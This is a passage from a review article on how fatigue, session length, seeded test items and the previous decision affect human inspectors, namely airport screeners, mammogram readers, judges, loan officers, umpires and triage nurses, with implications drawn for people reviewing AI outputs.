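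The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Becker and colleagues compared seeding with no intervention, and their students looked at 50 more displays when there were seeds. Chen and Howe held the workload constant and tested whether a second reader would be a better use of the same effort. Their experiments were also small, with seven pairs of readers in each. Still, the contrast suggests, as a rule of thumb, that seeding helps most when people miss faults because they never look at them, and mostly adds false alarms when they look but can't recognize the fault. A password left in a program is easy to recognize once someone looks at it, but a subtly wrong calculation is not, so seeding a queue with passwords would be unlikely to help anyone find the calculation error.

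### Threat Image Projection

Airports already test screeners with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual and then learns that the threat was fictitious. Many countries require the system. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) puts the share of bags with a projected threat at about 1–4%.

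Its main purpose has been to train and monitor staff. The software records every answer, so managers can calculate each screener's catch rate. Those who fall below a set standard must retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted the system than at those that hadn't, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. Becker and colleagues doubt that the benefit would extend to every kind of weapon, because the seeds in their own experiments had to match the targets closely.

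Scores on projected threats may overstate how well screeners detect real ones. Screeners caught 88% of projected threats on average at the European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation in which screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. The figures come from different operations, and undercover testers may hide items better than software does. But Buser also notes that about a third of projected images look unrealistic, so screeners may sometimes notice that an image is fake rather than recognize the weapon.

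Screeners' scores on projected threats can be useful for comparing them even if the scores are too high. Buser compared the scores at one European airport with results from covert tests using real objects and concluded that the scores can be a valid measure if each screener has faced about 100 projected threats.

### Twenty-minute and sixty-minute sessions

European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, after which a screener must take a ten-minute break or switch to another task. According to an airport security expert cited in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), regulators probably borrowed this limit from vigilance experiments; it does not come from research on baggage.

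Researchers ran a four-month study at an international airport, using projected threats to measure detection. They randomly assigned screeners to two groups and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. Of these, 19 kept to the usual 20 minutes, while 22 could continue for up to 60 minutes or stop earlier if they felt tired. The screeners worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint and together judged more than 436,000 images. According to a summary by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the two groups caught the same share of projected threats.

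In the longer sessions, however, the catch rate fell over the session when images arrived at a high rate, as screeners sped up to cope. It held steady when images arrived at a low or average rate. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern in sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. It didn't fall when they handled images more slowly.

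At every workload, the screeners in the longer sessions rejected fewer bags and decided faster as time passed. In an earlier laboratory experiment by the same research group, professional screeners worked for an hour, either straight through or with a break every 20 minutes. Sensitivity did not decline in either condition, but after the first 20 minutes the screeners' criterion became stricter, meaning they needed more evidence to reject a bag. This shift may explain the fall in rejections during the longer sessions. Breaks did not affect performance, although screeners who worked without them reported more distress.

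Buser and colleagues think regulators should consider sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. Their evidence for a full hour is weaker, because the average session in the longer group lasted only about 35 minutes, and screeners who felt their attention slipping could leave. Differences between individual screeners accounted for far more of the variation in catches than time and workload did.

The screeners also worked with seeded queues throughout. About one image in 46 contained a projected threat, so a screener encountered one roughly every seven minutes and got immediate feedback on it. The steady catch rate is therefore good evidence about people who regularly find something, but much weaker evidence about a reviewer who approves AI outputs for an hour and never encounters a bad one.

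## Breast screening and the trial that reversed the reading order

Specialists who read screening mammograms have no seeded items to keep them alert. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has a cancer that screening detects, so a reader can easily get through two or three lists of patients without coming across one. A reader who misses a cancer may not find out for years. Laboratory evidence suggests that readers' detection rate should fall as a session goes on, and English researchers tested this on images from more than a million women.

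### Two readers and a batch of forty

The English programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Each mammogram consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. Two specialists examine the images separately, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A recall is equivalent to rejecting an item. About four in five recalls are false alarms, meaning that the woman has no cancer.

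If the readers disagree, a third reader or a panel arbitrates, and arbitrators turn down many recalls. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers 401,682 women whose mammograms two readers assessed independently. Among women attending for the first time, the first reader chose to recall 9.57% and the second 8.86%, but the centres recalled only 7.52% after arbitration.

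Both readers normally work through a batch of about 40 women in the order of their appointments. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, reasoned that if attention fades over a batch, both readers are at their worst for the same women, those at the end of the list. If one reader went through the list backwards, those women would get one fresh reader. That reader would catch some cancers that the tired one had missed, and their disagreement would send the case to arbitration. The researchers therefore expected more disagreements, more recalls and more cancers found.

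The researchers had some evidence that time since a break matters. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) examined four years of records from one centre, where seven readers judged more than 170,000 cases. Recall rates were 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten. But a reader who recalls more women after a break may be seeing more or may just be more easily worried, and the study was too small to measure cancer detection. Records from eight centres suggested that reversing the reading order might help readers find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women, so the researchers planned a trial large enough to detect that difference.

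### The trial of 1.2 million women

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) reported the trial's result in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*. The trial ran for a year at each of 46 English centres, more than half of the national total. In it, 360 qualified readers read mammograms from 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches. About half of the readers were radiologists, and most of the rest were specially trained radiographers.

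Just before a reader opened a batch, software randomly assigned it to one of four arrangements: both readers went forwards, both went backwards, only the first went backwards, or only the second did. Nobody normally reads backwards, but the trial included the arrangement in which both did so that a reader working backwards couldn't tell whether their colleague was too.

| Outcome | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
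|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Woman recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference to any of the three. This null result is informative because the confidence interval for detection excludes an increase of 0.05 percentage points, or one extra cancer per 2,000 women. The researchers also found no effect in the first and last five cases of each batch, where the two readers should differ most in how fresh they are. Reversal also did not help with women under 53, whose denser breast tissue is harder to read, or with batches read later in the day.

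One weakness of the trial was that about 13% of women in the opposite-order group didn't get the intended reading, mostly because readers went back to a case or called it up by its barcode. The researchers kept these women in the analysis, which would make a real effect look somewhat smaller but would not hide a large one.

A more serious worry is that only 16 of the 46 centres hid the first reader's decision from the second. If second readers copied the decisions they saw, changing the order in which they read cases could achieve nothing. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, measured this copying in the trial's data. Among women attending for the first time, second readers recalled 74.7% of those the first reader had recalled if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. They recalled about 2.3% of those the first reader had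 cleared, whether or not the decision was visible. Second readers were therefore influenced by seeing a recall but not by seeing a clearance.

That is reassuring for the trial, since its hypothesis depended on second readers catching cancers that the first had missed. But Cooper and colleagues were mostly comparing different centres, which may have differed in other ways. In the 16 centres that hid the decisions, detection was again 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The confidence interval was wider, from −0.05 to 0.07 percentage points, so the data from those centres alone can't exclude the benefit the researchers hoped for.

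The comparison between groups measures how two readers perform together, so it can't show whether each reader got worse. A colleague and an arbitrator might have made up for the decline. The researchers therefore looked at first readers on their own. Their odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the fortieth case as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048), but their recall rate dropped from 6.4% to 4.6%. In *What's the sweet spot for batch reading mammograms?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Taylor-Phillips said readers seemed to get "into the zone".

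It is odd that such a large drop in recalls did not show up in the comparison between groups. If both readers recall more women at the start of a list, reading in the same order should make them agree more often. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers differ too much for that. One may worry about faint asymmetries and another about distorted tissue, so they recall different extra women early in the list. Reversing one reader's order would then spread recalls more evenly through the list without changing the total.

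### Up to 200 women since the last break

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for attention to fade, but many readers go straight from one batch to the next. In their 2024 analysis of the trial data, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the time stamp on each decision to count how many women a reader had assessed since their last break. They defined a break as 20 minutes or more without entering a decision. They followed each uninterrupted run up to the 200th woman, which for most readers meant more than two hours of work.

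By then they also had three years of follow-up, so they could count cancers found through symptoms after a clear screening result. Screening detected cancer in 8,761 (0.82%) of 1,069,566 women. Another 2,046 had a cancer that screening did not detect, but some of them will have developed it after the mammogram, so not all of these were misses.

The researchers found no significant fall in the catch rate over the 200 cases. The recall rate fell steadily, from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% by the 40th woman, 3.69% by the 100th and 3.24% by the 200th. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last rates would amount to 28,400 recalls. These rates are lower than those in the 2016 report partly because they come from a model that adjusts for age and previous screening. Readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55.

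These figures come from records of ordinary work, so something other than time on task might have produced them. The reversed batches rule out differences between the women at the top and bottom of the list, because recalls fell as readers worked through it from either end. The researchers also checked whether quick, relaxed readers were choosing longer sessions and so dominating the later positions. When they compared sessions of similar minimum length, the decline was still there.

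Recall rates rose again after breaks. After at least eight hours away from the work, readers recalled 5% of women at first and 3.5% by the 200th. When the researchers counted every gap of 20 minutes or more as a break, the rates were 4.7% and 3.2%. A short break seems to reverse part of the decline, and a night's rest more of it. Mackworth's subjects detected more signals after a rest, but these readers mainly raised more false alarms, with no clear gain in cancers detected. The researchers concluded that screening centres should let readers work through as many as 200 cases and choose their own breaks.

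The steady catch rate is less certain than the fall in recalls. For every five further women, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 100 women, the estimate is about 4% lower odds. Over 200 women it is about 8% lower, with an interval from 21% lower to 3% higher. The data are consistent with no decline or a modest one.

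### A stricter criterion and a small loss in Norway

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that, as a session goes on, readers develop a lower quitting threshold and a stricter criterion, the two changes in Wolfe's model of rare targets. This fits the faster reading, the fall in recalls, and their finding that d′ stayed about the same while the criterion rose.

They also have to explain why readers apparently missed so few additional cancers, since a stricter criterion should make them miss some. They argue that English readers start out very lenient and recall women with barely any sign of disease. When the criterion tightens, readers stop recalling these women first, and hardly any of them have cancer. Experts can also get a general impression of whether a mammogram is abnormal within about a quarter of a second, so cutting the search short may reduce their accuracy less than it would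 a novice's.

Even so, the bell-curve model from the first section predicts some drop in the catch rate. Readers raised false alarms on 4.7% of healthy women in the first 30 cases after a break of eight hours or more, and on 3.5% after the 90th case. If a reader's catch rate began at 80% and d′ didn't change, that shift would lower it to about 76%. A drop of this size is well within what the English data allow.

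A loss of roughly this size did appear in Norway. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Norway also uses two readers, but each scores the case from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 sends it to a joint discussion. Between the 10th and the 150th position in a batch, correct positive scores fell from 4.0 to 3.7 per 1,000 readings. The catch rate fell from 88.6% to 85.9%, and the false-alarm rate from 5.2% to 4.1%. Radiologists sped up here too, from a median of 35 seconds to 23, and the researchers estimate that faster reading accounted for 17% of the decline in correct positives.

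The Norwegian cases were plainly not read in random order. The first three cases in a batch yielded nearly twice as many correct positives as those after the 66th, probably because radiographers or first readers had alerted their colleagues to suspicious cases. Backmann and colleagues excluded those first three positions, but similar sorting further down the list could explain part of the decline. They also counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had caught it, so the true detection rates must be lower than those reported.

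Still, the Norwegian figures look very much like a shift in criterion. The formulas in the first section give a d′ of about 2.8 at the 10th, 150th and 300th positions, while c rises from 0.21 to 0.33 to 0.46.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the two countries differ because a stricter criterion would make Norwegian readers miss more cancers than it would in England, given where they start. They cite Norway's lower detection rate as evidence. (They give the English rate in that passage as 88 per thousand, which must be a slip, since their results put it at 0.82%.) But the two countries may differ little. Over the first 100 cases, correct positives in Norway fell by about 5%, while the best estimate for England is a fall of about 4% in the odds of detection. The Norwegian study had nearly three times as many readings, so a decline of that size could be statistically significant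 there but not in England.

Whether the shift is good or bad depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. Between the 10th and 150th positions, a Norwegian radiologist missed about one more cancer for every 37 false alarms avoided, though the second reader might well catch that cancer. Backmann and colleagues lean towards batches of 60 to 70, well below the 200 that the English researchers would allow.

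### Eyes that adapt and radiologists at the end of the day

Other researchers attribute the changes to *visual adaptation*, in which the eye adjusts to a repeated texture so that anything unusual stands out more. Abbey, Webster and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Sequential reading effects in Dutch screening mammography*, after finding that suspicion scores and reading times both fell later in a batch. An American study of 121,652 exams, described in AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost*, also found that false alarms and reading time changed over a batch. Adaptation ought to improve d′, so the steady d′ in England and Norway is some evidence against it as the main cause.

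Adaptation implies that the order of cases could matter even to someone who isn't tired. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms*, with 13 radiologists and mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read them in random order, in order of increasing breast density, and in groups that software had matched by appearance. Compared with random order, sorting by density mainly saved time, cutting reading from 27.9 to 24.3 seconds. Overall accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the share of cancers caught stayed at 81%. Grouping by appearance did not improve accuracy and made reading slightly slower.

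The hours worked in a day may have a different effect from the number of cases since a break. In an American study of more than 97,000 mammograms, less experienced radiologists recalled more women and raised more false alarms the more hours they had worked that day, according to MDedge's *Radiologist fatigue affects breast imaging interpretation*. In Norway, by contrast, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2020), in *Time of day and mammographic reader performance*, sorted the same 2.9 million readings by time of day and found that radiologists caught cancer less often and raised false alarms less often as the day went on. A tired reviewer may therefore flag more cases or fewer, and inexperience might be one reason for flagging more.

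### Why these readers held up better than laboratory watchers

Breast-screening readers in England must each assess at least 5,000 women a year, while many subjects in vigilance experiments had hardly any practice. But expertise probably isn't the whole explanation. Backmann and colleagues cite experiments with test sets of medical images in which people caught fewer abnormalities and raised fewer false alarms as they read through 100 chest X-rays, 60 X-rays of possible fractures or 100 chest scans. There was no such decline over 27 to 50 mammograms, though those sessions were also shorter.

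In a laboratory, no patient suffers if the reader misses something. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the conditions of vigilance experiments create the decrement they are meant to measure. Screening staff have real patients and get feedback, though slowly. Under the NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, readers discuss their own recall and cancer detection rates at a yearly appraisal, sit external tests, and take part in reviews of cancers that appeared between screenings. A reader who drifted into clearing nearly everyone would eventually show up in those figures.

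Readers also control their pace and can stop when they like. This probably helps them, but it complicates the evidence, because the records contain a 200th case only when a reader chose to carry on that far. Comparing sessions of similar length accounts for differences between readers, but not for a reader who continues when alert and stops early when tired. The trial also can't show how well the same reader would do if a manager made them continue, because the researchers didn't measure tiredness, working hours or the reasons for breaks.

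### How far this applies to reviewers of AI outputs

A reviewer of AI outputs who knows the subject, sets the pace and takes breaks at will is more like these readers than like someone watching Mackworth's clock. The screening results are a good reason to doubt that an hour or two of work must ruin such a reviewer's ability to tell good outputs from bad. They are also a reason to expect the reviewer to decide faster and reject fewer outputs as the queue goes on.

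Rejecting fewer items could lower an AI reviewer's catch rate more than a radiologist's. English centres recall nearly five women for every cancer they find, so many of the recalls they give up can be false alarms. Suppose an AI reviewer has the same d′ as the 80% reader above but rejects only 0.5% of good items. That reviewer starts with a catch rate of about 48%, and the same shift in criterion lowers it to about 42%. The reviewer loses one catch in eight, while the 80% reader loses one in twenty.

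Screening readers also know roughly how common cancer is from their training and yearly statistics, so a run of clear mammograms should hardly change their expectations. Someone reviewing a new AI system may not know how common problems are, so their criterion might move much further over the same number of items.

An opinion that comes with an item may influence reviewers more than the item's position in the sequence. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 11 Scottish readers and found that second readers agreed more often with a first reader who had more experience than they did. They also cite an experiment in which wrong suggestions from an AI system swayed mammogram readers at every level of experience, especially beginners. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based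 mammography screening* describes a German screening programme in which AI software labelled some mammograms as normal before radiologists read them. Radiologists spent 43% less time on those than on the rest. Some of that difference must be because the labelled mammograms were easier to read, but it is still larger than the 25% by which English readers sped up over 200 cases.

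## Radiologists, asylum judges and loan officers: how one decision affects the next

The previous item can shift a reviewer's judgement even if the reviewer isn't tired. In experiments on perception, serial dependence makes people see an image as more like the previous one than it is. In courts, banks and baseball, alternation bias makes people who have just said yes slightly more likely to say no.

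### Radiologists and the previous lesion

Serial dependence is probably useful in everyday life. A cup on a table looks much the same from one second to the next, so blending the latest glimpse with earlier ones smooths out blinks and shadows. But it causes errors when successive images are unrelated, as with mammograms from different women.

In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) tested whether trained readers make these errors. They recruited 15 radiologists at a conference in Chicago, 13 of whom completed the study. The simulated lesions were light-grey blobs from a ring of 147 shapes, which the researchers made by creating three random shapes and generating 48 intermediate steps between each pair. On each of 255 trials, a blob appeared for half a second on a section of a real mammogram, slightly away from where the radiologist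 was looking. After a screen of visual noise, a second blob appeared, and the radiologist adjusted it with the arrow keys until it seemed to match the first.

The radiologists' answers shifted towards the previous blob by about 13% of the difference between the two blobs. If the previous blob was ten steps further round the ring, the answer moved about 1.3 steps towards it. This shift is small compared with their average error of 9.2 steps, but 12 of the 13 radiologists showed it. The answers of eleven students with no medical training shifted by about 14%, so expertise did not obviously reduce the effect.

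The pull occurred only between fairly similar blobs and came from at most two trials back, or about ten seconds. For the radiologists, it also disappeared when the two blobs were on roughly opposite sides of the screen's centre. Manassi and colleagues argue that the radiologists were therefore not just repeating their previous key presses, since that habit would not depend on where the blobs were. But the effect of distance was borderline significant, and the students didn't show it.

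As a better safeguard, the researchers checked whether answers also leaned towards the next blob, which the radiologist had not yet seen. Such a lean would have to come from a flaw in the analysis or a personal habit, such as favouring one part of the ring, but they found no such lean.

The experiment can't show whether the pull fades because time passes or because other items come in between. If time is the cause, little of the pull would carry over from one woman to the next in English breast screening, where readers spend about a minute on each. It could still affect how readers judge the four images of the same woman, but it might help there, because the images are related.

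Ren, Canas-Bajo and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with more realistic pictures, since grey blobs don't look much like cancer. For *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram*, they trained an image-generating AI on mammograms with benign or malignant growths and used it to make 20 rings of 147 artificial mammograms. Eighty people without medical expertise took part online, and the researchers excluded three who had pressed the space bar throughout without adjusting anything.

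Answers again leaned towards the previous image, and about half as strongly towards the one before that. When people's answers landed in the wrong third of the ring, errors towards the previous image were about seven percentage points more common than errors in the opposite direction. This time the check with future images showed a modest bias, although the effects of the two previous images were significantly larger.

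Participants in both experiments reported the shape or image they thought they had seen. They weren't asked whether it showed a tumour, so neither experiment measured missed cancers. A shift of a step or two would change a diagnosis only in a borderline case, and Ren and colleagues say that their results don't establish any effect on clinical practice.

The half-second glimpse is also unlike real reading, and longer viewing can reverse the effect. After people look at fatty breast tissue for long enough, visual adaptation makes an intermediate image look denser than it is.

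### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked at verdicts instead of perceptions. They compared the chance of a positive decision (granting asylum, approving a loan or calling a strike) after another positive decision with the chance after a negative one. If cases arrive in random order and people judge each on its merits, the previous decision should not affect that chance.

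The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 American immigration judges between 1985 and 2013. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and judges hear them in order of filing. The strength of applications can still vary over time, for example when refugees arrive from a new war. But that would make neighbouring decisions more alike, so it can't explain alternation.

The lending data come from an experiment in India by Cole, Kanz and Klapper. Bank loan officers with an average of ten years' experience reviewed real past applications in random order, six per session. The researchers knew which applications had led to sound loans, so they could identify mistakes.

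When a baseball batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the home-plate umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area defined in the rules, and a ball if it didn't. Chen and colleagues had about 1.5 million of these calls by 127 umpires, and tracking data that located each pitch to within a square centimetre.

All three groups showed alternation bias. The table gives the change in the chance of a positive decision, in percentage points.

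| Group | After one positive decision, compared with one negative | After two positive decisions, compared with two negative |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | 0.5 lower overall; 3.3 lower for similar cases on the same day | 5.5 lower |
| Loan officers | 8 lower when pay did not depend on accuracy | 7.5 lower across all pay schemes |
| Umpires | 0.9 lower | 1.3 lower; 2.1 lower if the pitches were consecutive |

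The 3.3-point figure excludes judges who grant or refuse nearly everything. It covers pairs of cases in which the applicants had either both come forward themselves or both applied after the authorities detained them. In that group, alternation changed the outcome of about 1.6% of cases. The effect was about three times as strong when both applicants had the same nationality.

The most recent decision had the most effect on the next one. Judges who had refused one applicant and then granted the next were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant a third than judges who had refused two in a row. Judges who had granted the first and refused the second did not differ significantly from those who had refused both. This is hard to explain by an informal quota, since the judge had granted one case out of two in either order. Umpires showed the same pattern. Loan officers did not, though there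 were far fewer of their decisions to analyse.

Alternation was stronger among judges with less than eight years on the bench, and individual judges alternated less as they gained experience. Older and more experienced loan officers also alternated less, as did those who spent longer on the current file.

The loan experiment also tested different ways of paying officers. Under one scheme, officers earned 20 rupees for every approval, good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. Under the strictest, they earned 50 rupees for approving a sound loan and lost 100 for approving a bad one. Among officers who approved a moderate share of loans, a previous approval lowered the chance of another by 23 percentage points under the first scheme, enough to change 9% of decisions. When pay depended on accuracy, the drop was only 5 points. High stakes alone may not reduce the effect, since umpires alternated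 slightly more at important moments in a game.

Most sessions in the loan experiment contained exactly four sound loans and two bad ones, so an officer who knew this could sensibly have alternated, expecting a bad loan after several good ones. But the researchers had told the officers that the files came at random from a large pool. Officers also alternated least when accuracy paid best, which suggests they hadn't noticed the pattern.

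### Gambler's fallacy or contrast effect

Chen and colleagues favour an explanation based on the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a short run of chance events should resemble the long-run mix, so that a fair coin is "due" to land tails after several heads. In a model they adapt from the economist Matthew Rabin, the reviewer reasons as if drawing cases from a small urn without putting them back. Suppose the urn holds ten cases, five of which deserve approval. After one deserving case, only four of the remaining nine deserve approval, so the reviewer puts the chance for the next case at 44%. After two, the estimate falls to 37.5%. If cases are independent, the true chance stays at 50%.

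This mistake does more damage when the evidence is weak. By the formula for β in the first section, a reviewer who expects 44% of items to be good instead of 50% should require a fifth less evidence before rejecting one. If the two kinds of error are equally serious, the share of good items approved would fall from 85% to 83% for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.1, and from 60% to 42% for a reviewer with a d′ of 0.5.

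The loan officers were close to the second case. They approved 78% of sound loans and 62% of bad ones, giving a d′ of about 0.5. In baseball, alternation was at least ten times as strong for pitches near the edge of the strike zone as for obvious ones. Experienced people may therefore be just as prone to the fallacy but rely on it less, because they can tell more from what they are judging.

The rival explanation is a *contrast effect*, in which an average application looks weak because the previous one was excellent. The gambler's fallacy changes what the reviewer expects before opening the next file, while a contrast effect arises only after the reviewer has seen both files. Records of verdicts can't show when a judge's opinion shifted, so Chen and colleagues tested whether the strength of the previous case affected the next decision beyond the effect of its verdict. An outstanding application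 should create more contrast than one that barely passed.

They found no reliable sign of a contrast effect among judges or loan officers. But their measures of case strength were imprecise, and umpires were slightly more likely to call the next pitch a ball after an obvious strike, which is consistent with one. The researchers accept that they can't rule it out. They have stronger evidence that umpires weren't making up for earlier mistakes, because umpires alternated more after correct calls than after wrong ones.

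If a contrast effect is the explanation, a glaring fault in one AI output would make a subtle fault in the next look minor to the reviewer. The gambler's fallacy could make the reviewer too ready to approve an output after rejecting the previous one for any reason.

### The Israeli parole boards

*Decision fatigue*, the idea that making decisions wears people out and changes how they make later ones, should push verdicts steadily in one direction, whereas alternation moves them back and forth. The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which covers 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on prisoners' requests, mostly for parole. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped once for a snack and once for lunch.

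The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggest that tired judges chose the easier option of leaving things as they were. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals (7.4 minutes against 5.2), and their written verdicts were almost twice as long.

The fall to nearly zero depends on the last cases in each session. The published graph covers the first 95% of cases and shows a drop of about 65 percentage points. With only the first 80%, the drop is about 45 points, still far larger than any effect in the study of asylum judges, loan officers and umpires.

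The result is hard to interpret because nobody randomised the order of the cases. Danziger and colleagues argue that the order was arbitrary. Judges heard cases in the order the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers couldn't follow the hearings from their waiting room. Judges chose when to take breaks but didn't know what the next case would be. Prisoners at the start and end of sessions had similar numbers of previous convictions and had served similar lengths of time.

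Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected in 2011 that prisoners who appeared soon after a break were more likely to have a lawyer. If having a lawyer improves a prisoner's chances, favourable rulings would become rarer over a session even if the judge never tired.

In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) used simulations to argue that rational scheduling could produce a similar pattern and that the effect is smaller than it looks. A judge who wants to finish a session on time has reason not to start a long case just before lunch. Since favourable rulings take longer, they would tend to move from the end of one session to the start of the next. This explanation holds only if the judge can guess which cases will take long, which Danziger and colleagues say was impossible.

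Two of the original authors revisited these objections in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), using 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting. The chance of parole again fell with the number of cases since the last break, but only from about 60% to about 30%. The researchers analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately and accounted for the lawyers' experience, and concluded that neither legal representation nor lawyers' experience explained the decline. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were working towards a fixed session length.

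The new data make it more likely that the decline is real, and also that the original figure exaggerated it. They don't show whether the order was arbitrary. Meier and colleagues cite officials who said that the prison service set the order at random and that late vans or lawyers sometimes changed it. In the 2011 account, by contrast, the order depended almost entirely on when the lawyers arrived. Neither arrangement ensures an arbitrary order as reliably as the loan experiment, in which the researchers shuffled the files themselves.

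Even if the parole judges were tired, tiredness does not necessarily make people refuse more often. Meier and colleagues mention a study by Plonsky and others of asylum judges who heard up to five cases a day, in which earlier applicants were less likely to succeed. If tired reviewers choose whatever takes the least effort, whether they approve or refuse more often will depend on the job. A parole judge could save time by refusing, but a reviewer who must explain every rejection of an AI output saves time by approving.

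### Large field tests of decision fatigue

Researchers have reported decision fatigue in many other jobs. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them on healthcare. One of the largest studies in it examined 605,835 forecasts of company earnings and found that analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. In another study, Persson and colleagues found that an orthopaedic clinic scheduled surgery for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift but only about 20% of the last.

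Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, doubt much of the research on decision fatigue. Researchers have taken extra prescriptions of antibiotics and opioids, and more cautious advice about surgery, as signs of fatigue, usually after seeing the data. With so many possible signs, almost any trend over a working day can look like confirmation.

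Andersson and colleagues therefore set out their predictions in a plan that a journal accepted before they had access to the data. They studied 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care on a five-point scale. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give their own usual rating for the caller's type of complaint. They also expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent, because sending a caller to a doctor is a safe way to cut the questions short.

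The main comparison used the hours between 1 and 5 p.m., when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap and calls reach nurses on both shifts in a practically random order. Morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked for little more than half an hour and taken about four. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes, and found small differences in the opposite direction from what they had predicted.

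Andersson and colleagues report that the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. That ratio makes the null result look stronger than it is. Their statistical model treated differences of several points on the five-point scale as plausible in advance, so a very small difference counts as evidence of no difference. The estimates are more informative. During the overlap, nurses nearing the end of their shift rated calls 0.07 points more urgent, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.15. These results are compatible with a small effect, but not with one nearly as large as the fall in the parole study.

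In the same data, nurses gave the highest rating to about 15% of calls at eight in the morning and 21% around midnight. This rise doesn't show fatigue on its own, because different patients call at night, when local clinics are closed. Many earlier studies relied on time of day, so some of their trends may have similar causes.

The Swedish study is limited as evidence about oversight because the researchers didn't know the correct rating for any call and so couldn't calculate a catch rate. A tired nurse who overrated some calls and underrated others could make more mistakes without changing the average rating. The nurses also followed a computerised guide to symptoms, which may have kept their judgements steady. Their readiness to call a case urgent barely changed, whereas English mammogram readers became less willing to recall women as a session went on.

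### When the previous item attracts and when it repels

In these studies, when people glimpse similar images a few seconds apart and report what each one looked like, their reports shift towards the previous image. When people give yes-or-no verdicts on uncertain cases, each verdict is more likely to differ from the last, especially after a streak of identical verdicts. Judgements can also shift away from the previous image after a long look at it. Both effects are stronger when items are similar and close together in time, so these factors don't help to predict which effect will occur.

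Both could occur in the same review, but none of these researchers measured the two effects together, so nobody knows which would win.

In the parole data, by contrast, judges who had granted a larger share of requests earlier in the day were more likely to grant the next one, even after Danziger and colleagues allowed for differences between judges. A lenient mood or a run of stronger cases could explain this, and either might hide some tendency to alternate between granting and denying requests.

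People who review AI outputs usually study each one for more than half a second before giving a verdict, so repulsion seems the more likely effect. But it may be weak when bad items are rare. Asylum judges who granted or refused nearly every case showed almost no alternation, and a reviewer who approves fifty-nine of sixty outputs is in much the same position. The rarity of bad items probably affects that reviewer more than the previous verdict does.

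## Exam grading, questionnaires and data labelling: whether tired judges lean towards yes

Baggage screeners and mammogram readers flagged fewer items as a session went on. University graders appear to do the opposite and mark later work more harshly. Their job is much like reviewing AI outputs, since they read many attempts at the same task in a row, at their own pace, and decide how much fault to find in each.

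### An alphabetical default and 30 million grades

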